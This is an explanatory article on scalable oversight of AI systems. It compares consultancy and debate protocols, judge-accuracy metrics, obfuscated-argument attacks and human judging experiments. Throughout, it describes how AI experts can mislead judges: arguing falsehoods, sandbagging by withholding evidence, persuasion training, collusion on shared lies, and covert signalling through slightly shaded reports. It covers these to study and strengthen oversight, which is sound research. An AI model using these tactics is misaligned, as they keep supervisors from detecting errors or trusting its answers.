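# Supervising language models through unreliable experts: judge accuracy under consultancy and debate

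## Judges who must rely on experts they cannot trust

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check alone. Much of this research involves a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who must decide which answer to a question is right. The judge hears from an expert who knows more or reasons better than the judge, and whose claims the judge cannot fully check. If the expert were always right and candid, the judge could simply copy its answer. Researchers want to know how often the judge still gets the answer right when the expert may be mistaken, argue for a falsehood or hold back what it knows, and whether adding a second expert helps.

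Mathematicians were in the judge's position in October 2026. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, with most of the work done by an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had broken one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two borrowed. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain problems.

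A reader of one of those unchecked manuscripts has a claim that is either true or false and many pages of argument for it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. The academic also asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got the response that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". The reader then has two experts who disagree, and may be no better off, because the second model could be the one that is wrong.

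### The protocols

A protocol sets how many experts the judge hears and who chooses the answers they defend. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The other protocols below change some feature of debate or consultancy.

| Protocol | What the judge hears | Who chooses the answer |
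|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | No expert | The judge answers alone |
| Consultancy | One expert trying to persuade the judge | Chance: the right or the wrong answer, with equal probability |
| Open consultancy | One expert trying to persuade the judge | The expert |
| Debate | Two experts arguing for opposing answers | Chance decides which expert takes which side |
| Open debate | Two experts arguing for opposing answers | One expert chooses, and the other must oppose it |
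| Proposer-critic debate | One model defending its proposal, and a second model commenting on it | The proposer chooses, and the critic may agree or disagree |
| Single independent critique | An answer and one review of it, with no further exchange | Whoever wrote the answer |

Direct answering, in which the judge has no expert's help, is the baseline for the other results in the table. A judge who scores 80% with an expert's help has gained 30 points if she would have scored 50% alone, but nothing if she would have scored 80%.

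In the literature on language models, "debate" also often means a group discussion in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The models don't have to oppose one another, and no weaker party has to decide. Experimenters measure whether the group's final answer is better than that of one model working alone. This comparison is of little use for studying supervision, because the vote confirms any error that most of the models share. In judged debate, the experts have no vote and can affect the outcome only by influencing what the judge believes.

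### One question under two protocols

Michael and colleagues tested judges with reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories that only the experts could read. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. For each question, most readers given only 45 seconds with the story had chosen a wrong answer, while every reader given unlimited time had chosen the correct one. The judge saw two options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had rated the best distractor. General knowledge hardly helped because the stories were fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each option a probability between 45% and 55%.

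Here is an invented question of the same type. A freighter drifts with a dead radio. Why has the engineer not repaired it? Answer A is that he does not want a rescue ship to find him. Answer B is that he has no spare coil. A is correct, but the judge knows nothing about the ship or the engineer, so she assigns each answer a 50% probability.

In an example of consultancy, the coin assigns the consultant answer B. The consultant may write up to 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 quoted from the story. The software highlights the quotations, so the judge knows they are verbatim. The consultant accurately quotes the engineer telling the captain that the radio is useless without a new coil, but leaves out a later scene in which the engineer hides a spare coil in his boot. The judge asks whether the story ever shows the engineer with a spare. The consultant can lie and say no, which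 she has no way to check, or it can quote another line about how badly the ship is supplied. She moves to 75% for B and stops.

In a debate over the same question, two experts write their opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's. Each gets half of the consultant's allowance, 750 characters with up to 250 of quotation, so that the judge reads the same amount per round. The expert for B opens with the line about the coil. The expert for A quotes the scene with the boot. The judge can ask for another round, and now the expert for B has to explain the boot. Perhaps it claims that the hidden coil was burnt out. The expert for A replies that no quotation supports this, and the judge ends the debate at 90% for A. (In the real experiment she would see both speeches of a round only after both experts had submitted them, since the dishonest one often took longer and the delay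 could have given it away.)

Michael and colleagues scored the judge by

$$S = \log_2(p^*) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p^*$ is the probability that she finally gives to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she chose to continue. The logarithm makes it pay, on average, to report what she actually believes. The second term puts a price on her time. With one continuation in each session, the judge of the invented debate scores about −0.20 and the judge of the invented consultancy −2.05. Had she refused to hear anyone and written 50%, she would have scored −1. So a consultation can leave a judge worse off than ignorance does.

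This example favors debate because the expert for A found the scene with the boot and used it in time. If that expert had missed the scene, the judge would have been in roughly the same position as she was with the consultant.

### Four ways for an expert to be unreliable

In the consultancy above, the expert argued for a falsehood because a coin flip determined its side. Experts can also fail the judge in other ways, and a protocol that handles one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

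An expert assigned to defend a false answer can usually tell that the answer is wrong. The judge sees a one-sided case that mixes real quotations with confident claims, and the expert becomes evasive when her questions come close to the scene it has left out. She has reason to be on guard because she knows the expert had an even chance of being assigned a false answer. An opponent would also have something specific to point to.

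An expert that is honestly mistaken gives the judge far fewer clues than a deceptive one, because it answers every question in full. A judge who has learned to watch for evasion will find none, and may trust the answer more as a result. The sign error in the OpenAI manuscripts looks like this kind of honest mistake. A second expert helps if it does not share the mistake, but two copies of one model may well share it.

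Another kind of expert has been **selected or trained to persuade**. It may also be unaware that its answers are wrong. When human raters reward convincing answers but can't tell true ones from false ones, they also reward whatever makes a false answer convincing. The judge still sees the signs of quality she normally relies on, such as clear structure and an assured tone, but they are now weaker evidence of correctness. Showing the judge only the most convincing of twenty answers drawn from a model has the same effect, even without any training.

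An expert may **withhold effort or evidence**, which is called sandbagging when it is deliberate. The judge then gets a thin answer, a critique that picks at wording and misses the false step, or a statement that the text does not settle the matter. A weak expert produces all of these too. To tell the two apart, the judge would need to compare the expert's work with what it could have done, and in a single session only the expert can show her that. Withholding can also be harder to catch than an assigned falsehood, because the expert can mislead her using only true sentences, without making a false claim that a careful reader might notice.

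An expert can be untrustworthy in more than one of these ways at once. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human consultancies that judges had decided wrongly, and found that in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, who defended a falsehood by withholding it. The judges also said that consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying outright or hiding something in the story. An opponent who has read the same story can supply what the consultant left out, unless the opponent is withholding it too.

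### Two ways for an expert to be ahead

In the freighter example, the judge lacks only the story, and she could answer the question herself if she had the text and an afternoon to read it. This is an **information gap**, meaning that the expert has seen material that the judge has not. It suits experimenters because they can create the gap by hiding a document and already know the right answer. Verified quotations also help the judge by showing her parts of the story that she doesn't have to take on trust.

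A reader of the mathematical manuscripts can see every line of the argument but can't tell whether it holds. This is an **ability gap**, in which the expert and the judge see the same material but the expert reasons better. Quotation doesn't help much because the judge can already see everything. An honest expert has to break the argument into steps small enough for the judge to follow, or show her exactly where the other side's argument fails. A Lean proof similarly breaks an argument into steps a computer can check, which is why readers of the formalized manuscripts are in a far easier position.

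The two gaps can occur together. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the company published the results it judged significant enough. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland asked for the list of problems the model had failed to solve. Knowing those failures would give readers some basis for guessing how far to trust the model's unchecked successes.

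Michael and colleagues state that they tested only privileged access to a text, and that they do not know how their result carries over to differences in reasoning skill. It might not carry over, because a debater can answer an opponent's selective quotation with another quotation, but to expose a subtle error in step 14 of a proof, the debater has to make the judge understand that step.

### Why consultancy assigns the wrong answer half the time

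Michael and colleagues studied judges who consult an adviser arguing for an answer chosen by coin flip. They chose this arrangement as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs the second model rates highly. If the raters can't distinguish true outputs from false ones, the training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

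Consultancy pairs a non-expert judge with a single expert she can't trust. In half of the sessions, the expert is trying to deceive her. This even split keeps the comparison with debate fair, since in both protocols the judge starts with no reason to favor either answer. A model trained by RLHF may well be right more than half the time, so judges' accuracy under consultancy doesn't predict how well people do with an ordinary chatbot.

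Whether consultancy with an assigned answer is a worst case depends on how well the consultant lies. A judge can do rather well against a consultant that lies badly, because the lies are easy to spot. Ordinary training might also produce a model that misleads without being told to, and such a model shows different signs of deception from one that was instructed to lie. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. This is closer to how people use these systems, but the results then depend heavily on how often the consultant is right.

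### Measuring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final decision is correct. With a single expert it is worth splitting in two. Write $a_R$ for her accuracy when the expert defends the right answer, $a_W$ for her accuracy when it defends the wrong one, and $q$ for the share of cases in which it defends the right one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)\,a_W.$$

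Consultancy fixes $q$ at one half. A judge who believes everything has $a_R = 1$ and $a_W = 0$ and scores 50%, as does a judge who believes nothing. A judge with $a_R = 0.9$ and $a_W = 0.6$ scores 75%. The second figure is realistic, since dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. If the same two figures held with an expert who is right 90% of the time, she would score 87%, which is less than the 90% she would get by copying the expert. With these figures, her own judgment beats copying only when the expert is right less than about 86% of the time. In practice $a_R$ and $a_W$ would also change, since people trust an adviser more once they know that it is usually right.

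Splitting the judge's accuracy by whether the expert is right also gives the expert's persuasiveness, which is how often the judge chooses the answer the expert defends. With two options, this is $a_R$ when the expert is right and $1 - a_W$ when it is wrong. If the expert becomes more persuasive in both cases, $a_R$ rises and $a_W$ falls, so the average may hardly change. This split doesn't apply to debate, because one of the two experts always defends the correct answer. It does apply to open debate, where one can sort the cases by whether the first expert chose correctly.

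A hesitant mistake and a confident one lower accuracy equally. Calibration distinguishes them because it measures how closely the judge's stated confidence matches how often she is right. About 70% of the decisions she makes at 70% confidence should be correct. Michael and colleagues measured the mismatch by expected calibration error, which sorts her decisions into ten-point confidence bands, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands. If she says 95% on twenty questions and gets sixteen right, that band has a gap of 15 points. Calibration matters to a supervisor, who is likely to recheck a wrong decision made at 55% confidence but not one made at 99%. Calibration error needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a judge who answers 50% to every two-option question is almost perfectly calibrated but gives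 her supervisor no information about which answer is right.

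## What theory predicts when experts err, lie or hold back

A judge who has heard one expert can decide for herself, copy the expert's answer, or ignore it. Which choice pays best depends on how often the expert is right. Take an invented judge who decides correctly in 90% of the cases where the expert is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong. If the expert is right half the time, her accuracy is

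$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65.$$

Copying would score only 50%. As the expert improves, copying catches up. It beats her own judgment once $q$, the share of cases in which the expert is right, satisfies

$$q > \frac{a_W}{1 - a_R + a_W} = \frac{0.4}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.8.$$

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of an expert's right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the expert is right on 90 questions out of 100, the judge rejects 9 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so she would do better to accept every answer. If the expert is right on 80, the judge rejects 8 of each, so her accuracy is the same whether or not she acts on her doubts.

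This calculation holds $a_R$ and $a_W$ fixed while $q$ changes, although a better record would also make the judge more trusting. Both values also depend on how the expert behaves. An expert that has learned to persuade defends its errors better, which lowers $a_W$. If $a_W$ fell to 10%, the break-even point would drop to 50%, and the judge would do better to accept every answer from any expert that is right more than half the time. An expert that holds back can lower $a_R$, because it gives little support for its correct answers. If $a_R$ fell to 60% while $a_W$ stayed at 40%, a judge whose expert is right half the time would score 50%, the same as guessing.

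### Voting and shared errors

Following the majority of several experts improves accuracy if the experts are better than chance, but lowers it if they are worse. Suppose three experts each answer a two-option question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

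The gain from majority voting depends on the experts making their errors independently. Suppose instead that 60% of the questions are easy, and each expert gets those right 90% of the time. The other 40% contain a trap, and each expert gets those right only 40% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is now right on 97.2% of the easy questions and 35.2% of the traps, or 72.4% overall, so most of the gain is lost. With many more experts, the vote becomes almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the traps, so accuracy falls toward 60%, below the 70% of a single expert. Copies of one language model are likely to fall for the same traps. If they also share a reason to mislead the judge, they will deliberately vote for the same falsehood.

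A judge with only two experts has no majority to follow when they disagree, but she still learns something from whether they agree. Two independent experts who are each right 70% of the time give the same answer in 58% of cases, and that answer is right 84% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, she learns only that one of them is wrong, and to find out which, she needs to hear each expert's arguments against the other.

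### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning. Neither debater has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters often assign the sides at random instead, so one debater must defend a false answer.

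The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known about the passport problem or its solution, but each debater had a reason to tell her. She also didn't have to read a list of every relevant consideration. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and if both sides play well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice who cannot evaluate the moves in a professional game of Go can count the score at the end and see who won.

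Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, makes this precise. Replace the judge with a fast program $H$ that never makes a mistake. When one expert offers a statement $x$ about a question $Q$, the judge can settle any question that comes down to whether some $x$ makes $H(Q,x)$ answer yes. These are the problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them, a class called NP. If an opponent may reply with a statement $y$, the judge can settle whether

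$$\exists x\, \forall y \; H(Q,x,y),$$

that is, whether there is a statement $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. Each further exchange adds another layer. If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

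In a debate over how many primes there are below a billion, the judge only has to add, subtract, and check whether one number is prime. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

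Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that tried to name the digit from a few pixels, and two debaters took turns choosing which pixels it saw. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The lying debater had to name its false digit in advance, and did much better without this rule, when it could adapt its lie during the game. Neither debater could lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, because two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The verified quotations in the experiment by Michael and colleagues serve the same purpose.

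### What equilibrium play assumes

The theoretical result describes optimal play. More generally, Irving and colleagues hope for honesty at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so each always finds any flaw in the other's argument. They also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but neither will ever point out a mistake they share. Both debaters must also try to win. If one holds back the decisive objection, it is not playing optimally, and the theorem no longer protects the judge.

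Training may not reach the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, until one starts lying again and wins for a while. They hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will also try to be honest, but call this "far from a solid argument". Rewarding both debaters when both are honest might help, but nobody has a definition of honesty to base that reward on, so the debaters could collude on lies that agree with each other.

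The theory also assumes that the judge never errs, but people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which removes individual slips but not a prejudice that the judges share. Under their original rules, judges also had to vote against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, a debater playing optimally under this rule never lies. Michael and colleagues relaxed the rule, so their judges could still side with a debater they had caught lying.

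### Obfuscated arguments

When people played the debate game, they ran into a problem that the assumption of unlimited computing power had hidden. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody, including that debater, can find.

In one simple example, an honest debater argues, correctly, that the very large number RSA-2048 has prime factors, and a dishonest debater argues that it has none. The honest debater shows that a standard test identifies the number as composite and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because knowing would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint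 about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong without being able to name it.

A similar construction works for a false claim $F$ in formal logic. The dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. It then asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Together these imply $F$, which is false, so exactly one of them is false: $A$ if $A$ is false, and the conditional if $A$ is true. The debater defends each of the two claims in the same way, using a new 50–50 statement for each, and now has four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten steps it has 1,024 claims, and neither debater knows which one is false.

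In each round, the honest debater has to choose which half of the argument to attack. It guesses right half the time, so it reaches the false claim in only one debate out of 1,024. In all the others, the judge examines the claim the debater singled out and finds nothing wrong. She can't conclude that the argument is sound, but she also can't reject it for being long and intricate, because honest arguments often are too. Every step of an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one, so she would need to check a very large number of steps to notice the difference.

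Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because the two arguments look quite different and the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in its own proof would be easy to find. They worry more about ordinary subjects. They were able to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. An expert might be suspicious of an argument that takes a messy approach to a problem that usually has a clean solution, but that suspicion comes from having solved many problems and is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can verify.

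The judge can still rely on an argument if it is short enough that a search would turn up any flaw, or redundant enough that only many flaws together could overturn it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, beyond these cases, she can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified in full with their own computing power. In complexity terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a randomized program can check quickly. Debate could still help a judge with arguments too long for her to read, but not with the enormous ones that the original theorem seemed to allow.

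### Debate between limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe one version in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Alice claims that a long computation, some steps of which require human judgment, would output yes with probability at least two-thirds. At each step she states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Both debaters then contribute to a random number that fixes the bit, so neither can control it. Bob may stop the debate at any step and accuse Alice of misstating the probability. The judge then samples that step many times and compares the result with the probability Alice stated.

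Obfuscation fails here because Alice must commit herself at every step. Bob can repeat the computation as it goes along and stop at the first false report. If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least two-thirds against any opponent.

The guarantee assumes that the computation is $K$-Lipschitz, which means that a small error in the individual judgments changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K$ times as much. The number of samples the judge takes depends on $K$ but not on the length of the computation. Even with $K = 1$, the formula requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step, so it shows how the number of samples grows but is not a practical plan for a session with a human judge. The debaters must also write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every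 part of the code works, whether or not anyone doubts it.

Holland and colleagues raise a different concern about the same protocol: Alice could use it to signal something about a matter the debate was not meant to settle, even though the verdict would still be correct. The judge penalizes her only if her stated probability is off by more than a small tolerance, which is 1/600 when $K = 1$, so she can shade many of her reports slightly without losing. Each report conveys very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which leaves her less room but gives the judge more work. An expert that misleads by choosing which true statements to make has the same kind of freedom.

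*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing out the full argument by changing the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. At the last level, the protocol compares Bob's probability with a human judgment. Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly said which way he was wrong.

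Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can assign each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, on which Bob is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he will be off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing. Bob therefore no longer loses for failing to find the flaw, as he did under the older rules, because Alice gains only if she can find a flaw in his probabilities.

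The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. It also guarantees that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average payoff low, using modest computing effort relative to hers, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\,\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning the majority would require reversing a quarter of the favorable studies, so $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

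A mathematical proof, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong, so $\rho$ equals $n$ when the proof is divided into $n$ subclaims. Alice can keep $\rho$ at 2 by repeatedly splitting the proof in half, which takes ten levels of splitting for 1,024 steps. But the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for $d$ levels of splitting, or 1/2,048 here. Bob must keep his errors below that amount for the reward to be meaningful, and the theorem's bound on his effort grows with the inverse square of the error he is allowed. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any saving over writing out the whole proof when every step must be correct. The savings come when evidence is redundant, as in the drug example.

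When Alice has a true claim but no stable way to argue for it, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as the safe choice, since true and false arguments of this kind look alike. The judge therefore loses some true answers where obfuscation would otherwise have led her to accept false ones. The protocol also doesn't help with expertise that can't be broken into subclaims, which was part of what worried Barnes and Christiano. In an early version, the definition of stability made the theorem wrong, and three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

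### When one expert might do better than two

The theory so far gives debate the advantage over a single adviser. Supporters of open consultancy argue that one expert can do better if it chooses which answer to defend. During training, the expert picks an answer, argues for it, and is rewarded with the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. After training, the judge accepts whichever answer the expert picks. An expert that seeks this reward will choose the answer it expects to be more convincing. If true answers are generally easier to argue for, it will choose the true one, whatever its private aims.

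Three toy models show how this could beat debate.

In the simplest case, the judge is noisy. Suppose arguments for the right answer average 52 on a 100-point scale of convincingness, arguments for the wrong answer average 48, and both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20. A judge who hears both sides and picks the stronger argument is right only about 56% of the time. The expert can't predict the noise, so it relies on the averages and always picks the right answer.

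In another model, the judge reads only Spanish, the expert doesn't know this, and only 10% of the text is in Spanish. The judge is certain when she can read the evidence and can only guess otherwise, so under debate she is right 55% of the time. The open consultant knows only that its justifications sometimes convince the judge, but never when they support a false answer, so it always argues for the truth.

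The remaining model concerns experts that must work a problem out before they know the answer. A debater with an assigned side risks helping the opponent by showing an honest calculation, because the result may support the other side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

The noisy-judge model assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether the judge hears it alone or next to its rival. Critics object that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A capable expert can write plausible proofs both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who hears only one may well accept it. In a debate, each side can attack the other's proof, and the judge has to choose between them, with probabilities that add up to 100%. In consultancy she judges each argument separately, so both could get 95%, and an expert then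 has little reason to prefer the truth. If the false answer is more convincing, open consultancy rewards the expert for choosing it every time, whereas assigning answers by coin flip would give the expert the right one half the time.

Supporters of open consultancy concede that the interaction between arguments often matters, and they expect open consultancy to do worse than debate once models are very capable. They consider when this will happen an empirical question. The noisy-judge model is also weaker evidence for consultancy than it appears, because a debater trained to win can choose its answer too, and would use the averages to do so, just as the consultant does. The benefit in that model comes from letting a trained expert predict the judge, which open debate can also do with an opponent present.

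### Accepting a claim only when it passes checks

Most people who question a language model have no second expert to consult. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examines when such a person has good grounds to accept the model's claims. In its protocol, the model's explanations can suggest what to look at next, but only checks that the person carries out count as evidence. The person must also know how likely each check is to expose a false claim, however cleverly the model answers.

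The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let $f$ be an upper limit on the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the person executes it correctly. Allowing for human error, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

$$\bar f = 1 - c\,(1 - f).$$

Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar f$. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out, and accepts it once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. If the claim is false, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with \$1 in a fair or unfavorable game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching \$20, so a person who sets $\delta$ at 5% accepts a false claim with probability at most 5%, whatever strategy the model uses.

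For example, a person can check a claimed product of two large matrices without redoing the multiplication. She multiplies both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If she executes each check correctly 95% of the time, $\bar f$, the bound on the chance that a wrong product passes one check, is 0.525, and she needs five rounds to get the risk of accepting it below 5%. The guarantee for true claims is weaker. The probability of accepting one is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. If the model always answers adequately, this is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. Adding rounds lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but gives her more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

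The judge may want to follow up her own suspicions instead of checking at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round has a fixed probability of being a random check. If that probability is one half, and her own questions catch nothing, she needs twelve passes in the matrix example instead of five.

The protocol is much less useful when an error could be in just one place. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that must satisfy a list of requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. An organizer checks requirements drawn at random. If only one of 100 requirements is violated, she needs 299 passed checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, even if she never makes a mistake. Checking every requirement once would take a third as many checks. An obfuscated argument with one flaw among 1,024 claims would need about 3,000 random checks.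 The method therefore depends on having a check, like the one for matrices, that is likely to fail even if there is only one error.

Under these rules, a model gains nothing by arguing persuasively. A model that withholds effort can make the person reject a true claim, because its answers may not be good enough to pass, but it can't raise the risk of accepting a false one above the limit. These results hold only if $f$ and $c$ are correct, and both have to come from the task. It is hard to see how to get them for a spoken judgment about history or strategy.

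### What the judge's trust rewards

Everything above measures success by whether the judge reaches the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. Suppose the expert chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. In a quick test on grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. That judge would therefore score above 90%, more than many careful protocols achieve with weak judges. But nobody would be supervising the model, and the score would fall sharply if the model began to lie.

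They propose instead to measure how much better the expert does by defending the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the expert argues for it, and $p_\bot$ the probability that she gives to the false answer when the expert argues for that. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

If the judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. They do add up to 1 in a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, because the judge scores both debaters from the same transcript. The log difference then carries the same information as the judge's score.

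For the judge at the start of this section, copying the expert gives the highest accuracy once the expert is right more than 80% of the time, but it has an agent score difference of zero because the expert gets full credit for any answer it gives. Her own fallible judgment, which accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 60%, has a difference of about 0.41. Copying is therefore better when she needs only one answer, but not when her verdicts train the expert, because it gives the expert no incentive to keep answering correctly.

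Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 math problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The judge's own beliefs, with no expert involved, scored 1.24, and a single argument with no questions allowed scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the expert, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge. The experiment was small and used one weak judge, and the models argued for falsehoods only because their prompts told them to. Because an average can hide rare failures, the researchers suggest also looking at the worst cases, since a model may need to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its supervisor to do harm.

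## Experiments with human experts

The theory of debate assumes players who find every flaw and a judge who never errs. To see what happens when neither is true, researchers have had people play every part. Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could read the text during that time. For some questions they saw only the text. For others they also saw quotations that the writers had picked for each answer, with or without the arguments.

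Judges were more accurate with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with the quotations, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. Judges slightly favored the answer with the longer argument, although right answers did not have longer arguments than wrong ones. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some because they found them too misleading.

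In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers add rebuttals, which the earlier experiment lacked. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges, allowed five minutes per judgment and let judges abstain. Judges were right on 74.8% of the questions with quotations alone, 72.8% with the opening arguments added, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the arguments still had no significant effect when the payments encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since raters gave every type of argument an average above 7 out of 10.

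Michael and colleagues changed this design in three ways. They hid the story from the judge, who might otherwise skim it and pay little attention to the arguments. They let the judge question the experts, and they let the judge prolong the debate so that no expert could count on having the last word. Their positive result doesn't show which change mattered. The extra rounds may not have mattered, because *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two when trained models debated.

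### The hidden-story experiment

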